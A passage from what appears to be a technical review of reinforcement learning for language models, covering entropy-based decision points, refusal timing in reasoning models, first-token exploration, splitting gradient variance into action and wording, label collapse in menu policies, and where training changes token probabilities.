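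On MATH500, 19.6% of the cuts chosen to favour large entropy jumps were decision points, compared with 5.6% of cuts at random positions. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the figures were 29.0% and 9.3%. Even among the quarter of entropy-based cuts with the largest jumps, only 33.6% were decision points on MATH500 and 50.6% on HumanEval. Entropy therefore narrows the search considerably, but most positions chosen by entropy alone are not decision points. The labels come from a single model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

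Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-Think with Confidence*, use a related signal to save computation. They generate the opening of one solution, find the position with the lowest confidence score, sample 32 continuations from there and take the most common answer. This used 3–30% fewer tokens than sampling 32 whole solutions, with broadly similar accuracy.

The saving is poor evidence that the chosen positions are decision points. In a check with DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2024, branching at the highest-scoring position, branching at the lowest-scoring position and sampling whole solutions all gave 86.0% accuracy. The score is also hard to interpret, because it averages the log-probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, and this average is lowest when one token dominates. As written, the rule therefore picks positions where the model is nearly certain, which is the opposite of its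 stated purpose.

### When a model settles on refusing

Resampling can also track a choice of behaviour, such as whether to refuse a request. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied this in four open models that write out their reasoning before they answer: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The prompts included harmful and harmless requests.

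For each prompt, they sampled eight reasoning traces and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final responses from each cut and used four classifiers to label them as refusals or not. If $q$ is the share of refusals after a given prefix, their measure is

$$\text{continuation variance} = \mathbb{E}\left[4q(1-q)\right]$$

The factor of 4 sets the maximum at 1. If the model refused at random half the time, the measure would average 0.875, because eight responses usually do not split four to four. After 20% of the reasoning, the measure was below 0.2 for all four models, and it fell further as the prefixes grew.

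We would see a value of 0.2 if the model gave the less common response about 6% of the time after every prefix, or if it chose at random after 23% of prefixes and always gave the same response after each of the others. An average over prompts cannot distinguish between these cases, but the difference matters for training because the second leaves some prompts with plenty of variation.

Low continuation variance also doesn't show that the first 20% of the reasoning determined the outcome, because the prompt may have already determined it. Ri and colleagues found evidence for this by training a linear classifier (a probe) on the model's internal state at the first token of the reasoning. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that did not, the probe ranked them correctly 84–95% of the time. That internal state depends only on the prompt and the first token, and the token alone was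 a much weaker predictor.

GRPO can compare refusing with complying only if a group contains rollouts of both kinds. This happens when early reasoning determines the decision differently in different rollouts, but not when the prompt determines it, because then all the rollouts make the same choice. Measuring how much $q$ varies between the eight traces for the same prompt would distinguish the two explanations.

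The experiment may also understate the influence of later reasoning. It treats a cut at 0% as the model with reasoning turned off, which suggests that the model answers immediately at each cut instead of continuing to reason. If so, consistent answers at the 20% mark would not rule out a different answer after more reasoning. In a separate comparison with 32 responses per prompt in each mode, turning reasoning on changed the majority decision for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and type of request.

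The wording of the reasoning is a poor guide to when the decision happens. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 final responses from before and after each switch and found that 71–92% of the switches made no statistically significant difference to the refusal rate.

### Unlikely first tokens

All the methods so far start from text the model is likely to write. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) instead forced models to start with unlikely tokens. The first token of a mathematical answer is usually an opening word such as "First", "Let" or "To". They ranked the 20 most likely first tokens for each problem, started a response with each one, and let the model finish it normally.

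For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the grade-school benchmark GSM8K, the top-ranked token had an average probability of 0.653 and the 20th had a probability of 0.000013, about 50,000 times lower. But accuracy for the two differed much less, falling from 87.69% to 85.41%. Across nine pairings of model and dataset, the probability ratio ranged from about a thousand to more than ten million, while the difference in accuracy never exceeded 6.3 points.

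The most extreme case was Gemma4-31B-it. It gave its top-ranked first token a probability of 99.5%, so the entropy at that position was close to zero, but its accuracy was almost the same when the response started with that token (96.66%) as when it started with the 20th-ranked token (96.63%). The model's first-token probabilities are therefore almost unrelated to which openings lead to correct answers.

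The openings also lead to different solutions. Kim and No removed the first token from each response and measured how much the remaining text varied in meaning. Choosing evenly among the 20 first tokens gave more varied continuations than ordinary sampling, although the model generated the rest of each response as usual. Even starting every response with the 20th of these tokens gave more variety than ordinary sampling.

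A nearly deterministic choice can thus lead to many solutions that the model could write but almost never does. Entropy does not reveal them because it measures how widely the model currently spreads its choices. Policy variance misses them too, since the 20th token, with a probability of 0.000013 and an accuracy difference of about 2 points, adds less than one hundred-millionth to the variance. Morris screening would avoid this problem by forcing the token.

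Openings with similar average accuracy may also differ on individual problems. One opening could help on half the problems and hurt on the other half, leaving the average unchanged. Trying several openings on the same problem would then produce both successes and failures for GRPO to compare.

Kim and No tested whether the extra variety helps training. For each problem, their method, REFT, randomly picks four of the 20 most likely first tokens and samples two continuations from each, giving a group of eight rollouts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained and tested on GSM8K.

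| How the training rollouts were sampled | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 84.53% | 98.64% |
| Forced variety at the first token (REFT) | 86.28% | 99.39% |
| Forced variety at the second token | 85.29% | 98.48% |
| Forced variety at the highest-entropy position in the first 64 tokens | 85.37% | 97.95% |

Over three training runs, REFT averaged 86.23% and ordinary GRPO 84.56%, with standard deviations of about 0.3 points, so the main gain is unlikely to be chance. The differences from the other two positions are smaller, about one point. Still, an analyst who added variety where entropy was highest would have done worse on both measures than one who added it at the first token.

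Unlikely first tokens can lower accuracy. With the base version of Gemma4-31B, before instruction training, accuracy fell from 70.01% when responses began with the top-ranked token to 55.30% when they began with the 20th. An analyst would need to check each model before assuming that its unlikely first tokens lead to accurate responses. This check is practical at one position, where 20 tokens with 64 continuations each take 1,280 rollouts per prompt, but not at every position in a long response.

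### Predicting a token's value from the model's internal state

Estimating the value of each candidate token without generating continuations would take less compute. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, tested whether a model's internal state contains the information needed to do this. They took 500 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in two to six of eight attempts, and chose one position in each solution, nearly always from the 5% with the highest entropy. They then sampled 128 continuations from each of the 2,715 candidate tokens with a probability of at least 1%, for a total of 347,520.

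On average, the best and worst candidates at a position differed by 7.3 points in success rate. Much of this gap could be noise. With 128 continuations per candidate, the measured gap between the best and worst of five equally good candidates would average about 10 points if their true success rate were 50%, and about 6 points if it were 90%. Many of these high-entropy positions may therefore have little effect on success, which is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that only a small share of entropy-based cuts were decision points.

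Yang and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict each candidate's success rate relative to the others at the same position from the model's internal state just after it read the candidate. They tested the probes on pairs of candidates whose measured success rates differed by at least 8 points. The best probe ranked 58.7% of pairs correctly, against 50% for guessing. The simpler predictors, such as the token's probability or identity, scored between 50.9% and 53.2%.

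The probe's score of 58.7% is hard to interpret. Noise in the measured success rates limits how well any probe can score, so the internal state may contain more information than the score suggests. But the score is also the best from many combinations of layer, type of internal signal and number of dimensions, and selecting the best tends to inflate the result. The candidate that the probe ranked highest fell short of the best measured candidate by 3.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 points for a random choice.

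The probe did better when Yang and colleagues used it repeatedly. On 100 held-out problems, it chose the token at up to 64 high-entropy positions per solution. They then sampled 128 continuations from each resulting prefix, and 54.51% were correct, compared with 50.21% under ordinary sampling, a gain of 4.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 8.28). Choosing uniformly at random among the same candidates gained 1.63 points, with an interval that includes zero, so part of the probe's gain may come from departing from the model's usual choices.

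Such a probe could help choose where to sample a limited number of continuations, but it is too inaccurate to replace them. Setting it up also takes considerable compute, since its training labels come from the same kind of resampling. The layers that worked best differed between models, so each new model would need its own labels. Reinforcement learning would add a further problem, because a token's value depends on how the policy continues after it, and training changes that.

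## Wording and action in agents that act through text

A language model that plays a game through text may write a paragraph of reasoning and then one command. The game responds only to the command, but GRPO adjusts the probability of every token in the paragraph. Some of the noise in GRPO's updates therefore comes from the model's wording rather than its choice of moves.

This noise is in the gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy's parameters. The earlier sections mostly divided the variance of the reward instead. Work on simulated robots had already divided the gradient's variance by source in 2018.

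### The 2018 split of gradient variance

A policy-gradient algorithm estimates its update at each step as a product:

$$\hat{g} = \hat{A}\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The first factor is the estimated advantage of the action. The second is the direction that makes the action more likely, which statisticians call the score (it has nothing to do with the reward). The product is noisy because a batch visits only some states, tries one action in each and follows one continuation from there. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, applied the law of total variance twice to give each cause its own term:

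$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{g}) = \Sigma_s + \Sigma_a + \Sigma_\tau$$

The state term $\Sigma_s$ measures how much the average update differs between states. The action term $\Sigma_a$ measures how much it differs between actions in the same state. The later-trajectory term $\Sigma_\tau$ is the variance that remains once the state and action are known, so it comes from what happens after the action.

They used this split to test action-dependent baselines. Algorithms usually subtract a baseline, such as the state's expected return, from each return, which reduces noise without changing the expected update. Several papers had proposed baselines that also depend on the action, and one reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude. But such a baseline can only reduce $\Sigma_a$. On a simulated humanoid robot, $\Sigma_\tau$ was much larger than the part of $\Sigma_a$ that an ordinary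 baseline leaves, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would have made little difference. Using a critic to shrink $\Sigma_\tau$ gave action-dependent baselines more room to help, but the ones the algorithm could learn did no better than ordinary baselines.

The reported gains had other causes. The code for one method, Q-Prop, rescaled part of its estimate but not the term meant to keep it unbiased. When Tucker and colleagues rescaled both, Q-Prop performed about as well as the standard algorithm. The six-orders-of-magnitude reduction in variance came from a poorly fitted critic, and an ordinary baseline achieved a similar reduction.

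*Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods* (Cheng, Yan and Boots, 2019) followed up with a method that also reduces the later-trajectory term. The relative size of the terms depends on the task. Tucker and colleagues expected the action term to matter more where a single action can decide the outcome, as when an agent walks along the edge of a cliff. The state term was small for their robots but can matter for language models. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) found that, for a fixed total number of rollouts, gradients were noisier with eight rollouts per prompt than with fewer rollouts on each of more prompts.

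### Separating an action from its wording

A robot's action is a set of motor commands, but a language model writes a string $y$, and a program extracts the action $a$ from it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLiD*, write the probability of the string as the probability of the action times the probability of the wording given that action. Taking logarithms and then gradients splits the score in two:

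$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x) = \nabla\log\pi(a\mid x) + \nabla\log p(y\mid x,a)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the total probability of all the strings that lead to action $a$. "Wording" covers everything else about the response, including any reasoning. The split matches the earlier one between behavioural entropy and the spread of wordings.

The wording term averages zero for any given action. The probabilities of all the wordings of one action always add up to 1, however training changes them, so

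$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log p(y\mid x,a)\mid x,a\right] = \sum_y \nabla p(y\mid x,a) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

If the advantage depends on the text only through the action, multiplying by it keeps this average at zero. Averaging over wordings therefore leaves the expected update unchanged and removes a variance of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}^2\,\lVert\nabla\log p(y\mid x,a)\rVert^2\right]$$

The earlier agent searches the web half the time and otherwise answers from memory, with advantages of +0.4 and −0.4. Suppose it now has eight equally likely phrasings for each action, and every action and phrasing has its own logit. When the agent searches using the third phrasing, the update adds 0.4 × 7/8 = 0.35 to that phrasing's logit and subtracts 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.05 from each of the other seven. Over many searches, the third phrasing gains 0.35 one time in eight and loses 0.05 the other seven times, so its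 average change is zero. The update to the action is the same in every rollout, because rewarding a search and penalising an answer from memory both add 0.2 to the search logit and subtract 0.2 from the memory logit. With exact advantages, all the noise in this agent's updates therefore comes from wording.

Statisticians call this kind of averaging Rao–Blackwellisation. Eisenach, Yang and colleagues proved a general version in *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) for environments that respond to only part of an action. In their navigation task, the policy chose a vector but the environment used only its direction, and averaging over the vector's length roughly halved the gradient's variance. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) instead keeps the reasoning fixed and averages over the final answers that could follow it. A 2026 review, *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and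 Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, describes explicit use of the technique in language-model training as only just beginning.

The result fails if earlier reasoning can affect later actions. Chen and colleagues prevented this by leaving past reasoning out of later prompts. Agents in *RAGEN-2* (2026) see their reasoning from earlier turns, so the proof does not cover them.

The action term averages over reasoning but still includes its effect on actions, since training can make an action more likely by making the reasoning that leads to it more likely. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose commands made up 3–15% of the text they wrote. Reducing the weight of reasoning tokens to 10% worked best on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and 30% worked best on WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a weight of zero, training on WebShop eventually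 collapsed.

### How much of the score comes from wording

Chen and colleagues measured the split between wording and action on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid. They used a language model with half a billion parameters, not yet trained with reinforcement learning. In each of 24 positions, they sampled 48 responses, computed each response's score, and grouped the responses by the move extracted, with invalid responses as a separate group. They counted variation within a group as wording.

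When the model wrote only an answer, wording accounted for 71% of the score's second moment (its mean squared size). When it also wrote a rationale of up to 30 words, the share was 97%. A repeat with different positions and twice as many responses per position gave 69% and 98%.

For the agent with eight phrasings, the mean squared score is 0.5 for the action and 0.875 for the phrasing, so wording accounts for 64% of the total. These two numbers are the dispersions of the two choices, the same quantity that gave an upper limit on policy variance. The calculation does not include reward, so a large share does not mean that wording affects success.

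Another complication with the 97% figure is that 84.6% of the responses with a rationale were invalid. The invalid responses all fell into one group, so much of the measured variation was between responses that the game could not use.

Later measurements on Sokoban and Countdown address both problems. In Countdown, the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Chen and colleagues weighted each squared score by the action's squared advantage and left out invalid responses. They obtained the advantages from exact solvers, which determined whether each action left the puzzle solvable.

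| Policy | Valid responses | Wording share, unweighted | Wording share, weighted and valid only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, answer only, before training | 99.1% | 70% | 68% |
| Sokoban, answer only, after training | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sokoban, with rationale, before training | 16.1% | 94% | 53% |
| Sokoban, with rationale, after training | 99.7% | 96% | 94% |
| Countdown, answer only, before training | 99.5% | 29% | 30% |
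| Countdown, answer only, after training | 93.7% | 2% | 0% |
| Countdown, with rationale, before training | 76.2% | 82% | 78% |
| Countdown, with rationale, after training | 98.9% | 54% | 9% |

Weighting reduces the share for the trained Countdown policy with a rationale from 54% to 9%. This policy chose its most common action 87% of the time on average. An action chosen this often has an advantage close to zero, so the variation in the reasoning that accompanies it, which was most of the variation in the text, gets little weight. The 9% is imprecise (95% interval 2% to 27%) because only 12 of the 32 sampled positions contributed much to it.

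The weighted share is more relevant for training because the update multiplies the score by the advantage. Weighting also brings the reward back into the calculation.

### Removing the wording noise

If wording causes most of the noise, removing that noise should speed up learning. To test this, Chen and colleagues built a small FrozenLake policy whose reasoning was at most three tokens long, with three options for each token. A program could then list all 27 possible reasoning sequences and average over them exactly.

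With three reasoning tokens and exact advantages, averaging brought a batch's gradient much closer to the true one. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.88 with averaging and 0.62 without. But training hardly improved. In a set of experiments, most of which allowed invalid outputs, averaging increased the area under the learning curve by about 7%. A preregistered test that allowed only valid outputs set a threshold of a 10% gain. The gain was 1.3%, and averaging did better in five of eight pairs of runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that less wording noise does not explain their method's better benchmark results.

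The example with eight phrasings suggests one reason, because the noise there moves only the logits of the phrasings, which don't affect the reward. In a real model, wording and action share parameters, so some of the noise will also change the action probabilities. The experiments may understate the harm from that noise, because each step was scaled to change the action probabilities by a fixed amount. Ordinary training often limits the size of the whole gradient instead, so noise from wording can make the useful part smaller.

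Noise in the advantages seems to be a larger problem. For a FrozenLake policy with no wording, a batch's gradient had a cosine of 0.88 with the true gradient when the advantages were exact, but only 0.54 with GRPO's estimates. About 46% of decisions received no credit because every rollout in the group had the same result. Tucker and colleagues likewise found that later events caused more noise than the choice of action. In FrozenLake, GRPO's updates still achieved 58% of the improvement from exact advantages.

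*Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) reports larger benefits from treating an action as one unit. Giving all the tokens in an action the same credit coefficient, instead of one per token, raised success by 6.6 points on the household tasks of ALFWorld, 6.0 points on WebShop and 0.5 points on a search benchmark. On ALFWorld, variation between training runs fell by about half. However, sharing the coefficient changes both which tokens get credit and how noisy the credit is, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wording.

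### Training a model to choose from a menu

RLiD does not generate text, so its actions have no wording. A program lists the available actions and gives each a label such as A, B or C. The model reads the list once, and the training algorithm adjusts the probabilities of the labels directly. *Large Decision Models* (2026) introduced this way of using a language model.

Chen and colleagues compared menu policies with policies that write text, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters for Sokoban and one with 1.5 billion for Countdown. Their label regulariser penalises using some labels more often than others, averaged over a batch.

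| Policy | Sokoban success | Countdown success |
|---|---|---|
| Menu, with label regulariser | 44.5% | 44.4% |
| Menu, without label regulariser | 5.9% | 33.1% |
| Written answer only | 16.3% | 32.0% |
| Written rationale, then written answer | 5.9% | 30.7% |
| Written rationale, then menu, with label regulariser | 14.5% | 44.2% |

On Countdown, nearly all of the menu policy's advantage over a policy that wrote its answer came from the regulariser. Without the regulariser, the menu policy did no better. A regularised policy that wrote a rationale before choosing from the menu did just as well as one that chose without a rationale, but each training step took about twice as long.

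The regulariser was essential on Sokoban too, but it did not close the gap between the menu policy and the policy that wrote a rationale first. That comparison is hard to interpret because the rationales shrank to a single token in some runs and grew to the 64-token limit in others. The program also often had to end the rationale for the policy, and training did not fully credit the policy for when it stopped.

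Written reasoning did better than the menu policy in one case, with Qwen3.5-2B on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The policy that wrote a short rationale reached 85.8% and the menu policy 84.0%, though the rationale took about four times as much computing time. Qwen3.5-2B was already more accurate with a rationale before any training. With the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, the menu policy scored higher (78.6% against 75.9%). A rationale gives the model more computation before it answers, and the split into action and wording does not measure this benefit.

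### Collapse onto one label

Without the regulariser, the Sokoban menu policy ended up choosing the same label almost regardless of the puzzle. Language models prefer particular labels even before reinforcement learning begins. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* and found this preference, which arises mainly because the models give some label tokens a higher probability regardless of the options' content.

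Reinforcement learning can amplify a model's preference for an answer label. If a model already tends to answer A, its successful rollouts will contain many As, and an update that makes A more likely on one puzzle can make it more likely on every puzzle. The number of options in the training questions also matters. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained models on questions with two options and then tested them on questions with ten. These models chose A and B too often, while models trained on ten options used the labels more evenly.

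Text policies can collapse in the same way. On Sokoban, the policies that wrote only an answer gave their most common label in 36–100% of decisions, whereas the expected figure was 25% if they had responded only to the puzzle. The trained policy of this type in the earlier table had a wording share of zero, so a low share does not show that training went well.

Label preferences can also inflate a measurement of behavioural entropy. Suppose a policy always chooses the option labelled A, and a program shuffles the menu of four moves before each decision. The agent makes each move a quarter of the time, so its moves have the maximum possible entropy of 2 bits. Rewards may differ between rollouts, but the policy learns nothing because all the variation comes from the shuffling. An analyst can detect this by recording the labels as well as the moves.

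*RAGEN-2* describes template collapse, in which a model's reasoning varies between repeated runs of the same task but barely changes from one task to another. Entropy at a fixed input would not detect this, so the analyst also has to measure how much the reasoning depends on the input.

### What the audit can forecast

The wording audit is practical to run before training, since the FrozenLake measurement took only 1,152 responses per policy. It measures how much of the score's variation comes from wording at the start of training. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect this share to predict how well training will go.

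The share can change a lot during training. For policies with a rationale, the weighted share rose from 53% to 94% on Sokoban and fell from 78% to 9% on Countdown. Even when Chen and colleagues removed wording noise completely, learning improved only slightly.

The audit also counts a preference for a label as part of the action, so it cannot be used to predict label collapse. An untrained model's label preferences are easy to measure by shuffling the menu many times and counting how often the model chooses each label. These experiments did not test whether a stronger initial preference leads to faster collapse.

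Other simple measurements have limits too. In Sokoban, 86% of early responses with a rationale were invalid. Invalid responses fell to about 1% within 50 training steps, but success stayed near 6%, so they do not seem to explain why that policy learned so little. Comparing accuracy with and without a rationale before training would have favoured the right method for Qwen3.5-2B on ARC, but this is a single case.

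He et al. come closer to forecasting where rewards will vary. They measure uncertainty with a quantity called energy, calculated from a fixed model's logits. On Sokoban, prompts with higher average energy at the action tokens tended to have higher reward variance, with a rank correlation of 0.54. For reasoning tokens, the correlation was close to zero.

Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but none of the probabilities, so energy is not purely a measure of uncertainty. The correlation also concerns which prompts have variable rewards, not which decisions cause the variation or how much the policy will improve. Energy could still be useful for choosing training prompts if its value from one or two rollouts predicts reward variance that would otherwise take a full group to estimate.

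## High-entropy tokens and where training changes a model

Token entropy takes little compute to measure, so it would be a convenient way to predict where training will change a model if those changes fell mainly where the model started out uncertain. Work on this idea often merges three claims: that training changes uncertain tokens more than confident ones, that those changes produce the gains in accuracy, and that entropy can be used to identify the decisions on which success depends. The evidence is strong for the first claim, fairly good for the second (at least in mathematics), and weak for the third.

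### Where the changes fall

Much of this work builds on a June 2025 study by Wang and colleagues. In the million tokens of reasoning they examined, the tokens with the highest average entropy were words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", which link one step of an argument to the next. They called high-entropy tokens "forking tokens". Word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas had the lowest average entropy.

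They then trained the base version of Qwen3-14B for 1,360 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that loosens the upper clipping limit and skips groups in which every rollout earns the same reward. To see whether training moves the uncertainty, they took responses from the trained model and computed the entropy at every position under both models. The 20% of positions with the highest entropy under each model overlapped by 86.67%, where chance would give 20%. The overlap with the base model had been 98.92% after 16 steps and about 93% after 800. Entropy also changed most at the positions where it was initially high.

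A map of token entropy made before training therefore stays largely valid afterwards, at least on text the trained model writes. It doesn't show how the model's preferences change, because a 70/30 split between two tokens has the same entropy as a 30/70 split.

Verma measured the change in probabilities directly, on a small scale. Qwen3-14B generated the first 64 tokens of its answer to each of 32 mathematics prompts, always taking the most probable token, which gave 2,048 tokens in total. He then scored the same tokens with a checkpoint taken after 200 steps of reinforcement learning and recorded how much each token's log-probability had changed. The 5% of tokens with the highest starting entropy accounted for 49.9% of the total change, the top 10% for 70.3% and the top half for 99.8%. The rank correlation between entropy and change was 0.95.

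The probe covers only the openings of responses from one model, at one checkpoint, on one subject. Verma himself warns against extending it to agents that use tools over several turns.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger comparison, using four pairs of base and trained models on MATH500. The trained model's preferred token differed at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions in the base model's response. The base model's entropy at those positions was 7.6 to 12.6 times as high as elsewhere. The token the trained model preferred there was nearly always among the base model's five most likely, and was typically the second most likely.

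The pattern also depends on the training algorithm. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the full next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B before and after training. Under ordinary GRPO, over 98% of positions barely changed, and the larger changes fell mostly where the base model was uncertain. Under DAPO, over 83% barely changed, but the larger changes also reached many positions where the base model was confident. Raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% on a smaller model had a similar effect. This makes sense because the alternatives at a confident position all have low probabilities, and the limit restricts how fast a low probability can grow. A forecast based on entropy would therefore need to account for the clipping limit.

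### Why uncertain tokens move most whatever the reward

Much of this concentration follows from the way a language model turns logits into probabilities. When the policy samples token $o$ and the rollout has advantage $\hat{A}$, the basic policy-gradient update moves the logit of each token $v$ in proportion to

$$\hat{A}\left(\mathbb{1}[v=o]-\pi(v)\right)$$

where the indicator is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others. A token with a probability of 50% gets half of the advantage added to its logit, while one with a probability of 99.9% gets a thousandth. For an advantage of fixed size, the average squared length of this update is proportional to

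$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\left[\sum_v\left(\mathbb{1}[v=o]-\pi(v)\right)^2\right] = 1-\sum_v\pi(v)^2$$

which is the dispersion, the quantity that also sets an upper limit on policy variance. The formula contains no information about whether the choice affects success. Even if a faulty scoring program handed out rewards at random, the updates would be largest at uncertain positions. *GMTS* (2026) extends the argument from logits to the model's parameters and concludes that tokens with higher entropy tend to produce larger gradients.

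How researchers measure change adds to the effect. Suppose training raises a token's logit by 1 relative to the alternatives. If the token's probability was 50%, its log-probability rises by 0.38. If it was 99.9%, the rise is 0.0006, about 600 times smaller. Verma's measure would therefore show a strong link with entropy even if training had shifted the logits by similar amounts everywhere. Akgül's measure also favours uncertain positions, because the top choice changes only when another token overtakes it, which takes a much smaller shift when the two are close.

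Two other results suggest that the concentration is weak evidence of what a model has learned. *Sparse but Critical* found that supervised fine-tuning, which imitates given answers and uses no reward, concentrated its larger changes at uncertain positions even more than DAPO did, although it changed many more positions overall. The checkpoint in Verma's probe had gained 2.1 points in single-attempt accuracy on 30 problems from its training task, but its accuracy on AIME problems, when it reasoned at length before answering, had fallen from 45.8% to 22.2%.

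The claim that training changes uncertain tokens most is thus well supported for mathematical tasks, but mostly because of the arithmetic of probabilities. Dispersion needs no extra rollouts and should already predict much of where the probabilities move. Sensitivity analysis using policy variances or Sobol indices can take thousands of rollouts, so an analyst should check that these estimates predict the changes better than dispersion does.

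Entropy is also hard to separate from the probability of the sampled token. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) found that the two move in opposite directions across individual questions for two small Qwen models, so one study may attribute to high entropy the same effect that another attributes to unlikely tokens.

### Training on a fifth of the tokens

Wang and colleagues tested whether the changes at uncertain tokens produce the gains by training models of three sizes on either all tokens or only the 20% with the highest entropy. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

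| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Response length, all tokens | Response length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

On the 8B model, they also trained on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy. Accuracy was much lower than when they trained on all tokens, and they concluded that nearly all of the improvement comes from training on high-entropy tokens.

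The 8B result needs a comparison with randomly selected tokens, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) made in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*. They trained the same base model with a different dataset and a stricter marking rule, so their scores should be compared only with each other. Training on all tokens gave an average of 34.4%, the high-entropy fifth also gave 34.4%, and a random fifth gave 33.7%. Repeated runs varied by about as much as these differences. Matching full training with the high-entropy fifth therefore doesn't show that those tokens are a better choice than a random fifth.

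*Not all tokens are needed (NAT)* (2026) explains why random selection works. If every token has the same chance of inclusion and the selected tokens get proportionally more weight, the gradient is noisier but the same on average as with all tokens.

The results for the random subset and the low-entropy subset are still compatible. A random fifth of all tokens includes about a fifth of the uncertain ones, whereas the low-entropy 80% includes none of the most uncertain. The most likely explanation is that learning needs some of the uncertain tokens but not most of them.

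In the larger models, training on the high-entropy subset beat full training by 3 to 4 points. Redundancy does not explain this, because a random subset should at best match full training. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the high-entropy subset kept the models exploring for longer, which the next sections discuss. The models also wrote much longer responses, which may have helped. Running the random control at 14 and 32 billion parameters would show whether the choice of tokens matters at those sizes.

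In mathematics, *Entropy Is Not Enough* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did find that training on the most uncertain 10% or 20% of tokens beat both training on all tokens and training on random subsets of every size tested. However, this part of the study used only the thirty problems in AIME 2024, so it does not settle the disagreement.

### Swapping tokens between the base and trained models

Other researchers have looked for the source of the gains by mixing the two models' choices in one response. Akgül and colleagues let the base model write and inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two disagreed. Accuracy necessarily matched the trained model's exactly, because both models always took their most probable token and the corrected text was therefore what the trained model would have written. The experiment shows how few corrections are needed but doesn't identify which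 of them matter.

A more informative variant of the experiment inserted the trained model's choice only where the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, and kept the base model's choice everywhere else, even where the two disagreed. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained model exactly for one of the four pairs, came close for another, and recovered a substantial part of the gain for the other two. The setup did not guarantee this result, so it is good evidence that the choices at uncertain positions account for much of the improvement. The method still needed the trained model to supply the better tokens, because the base model's entropy indicated only where to intervene.

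*Sparse but Critical* swapped sampled tokens between the two models, in both directions, at the positions on AIME 2024 where their distributions differed most. The counts below exclude swaps where both models chose the same token.

| Swap | Tokens swapped per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO tokens into base responses | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| DAPO tokens into base responses | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
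| Base tokens into GRPO responses | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base tokens into DAPO responses | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Accuracy rose or fell steadily as the number of swaps increased. The gains therefore come from many small corrections, which is a problem for any method that looks for a few critical forks above a threshold. Many of the swapped tokens also looked interchangeable to a human reader, so an analyst who sorted them by meaning might have dismissed them as differences of wording.

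These swaps depended on how much the distributions differed, and the DAPO results showed that distributions also differ at confident positions. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared several ways of choosing positions. Ranking tokens by the signed change in their log-probability after training recovered the trained model's accuracy with fewer swaps than ranking by entropy or by how much the distributions differed. That ranking requires the trained model, so it can't be used as a forecast, but it shows that ranking by entropy selects many positions where a swap achieves little.

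Akgül and colleagues also tested whether entropy could guide training without a trained model to copy. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, samples 20 rollouts on each of 50 problems that the base model sometimes solves. At high-entropy positions, it makes the tokens of successful rollouts more likely and those of failed rollouts less likely. It keeps the model's predictions at other positions close to the base model's. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two versions of the same model trained with full reinforcement learning scored 41.0% and 48.5%. Akgül and colleagues put the cost of ReasonMaxxer at about $5 and estimate that the other two training runs cost $600 and $6,300.

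Of these experiments, this one comes closest to acting on a forecast, because the positions come from the base model alone. But random subsets did well in the previous experiments, so we would have to repeat the procedure with randomly chosen positions to see how much of the gain depends on entropy.

### Entropy as a limit on credit

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, offer a reason why uncertain tokens should matter that goes beyond the size of their gradients. They ask how the probability of a token would change if we knew how the rollout ended. By Bayes' rule, the probability in hindsight is

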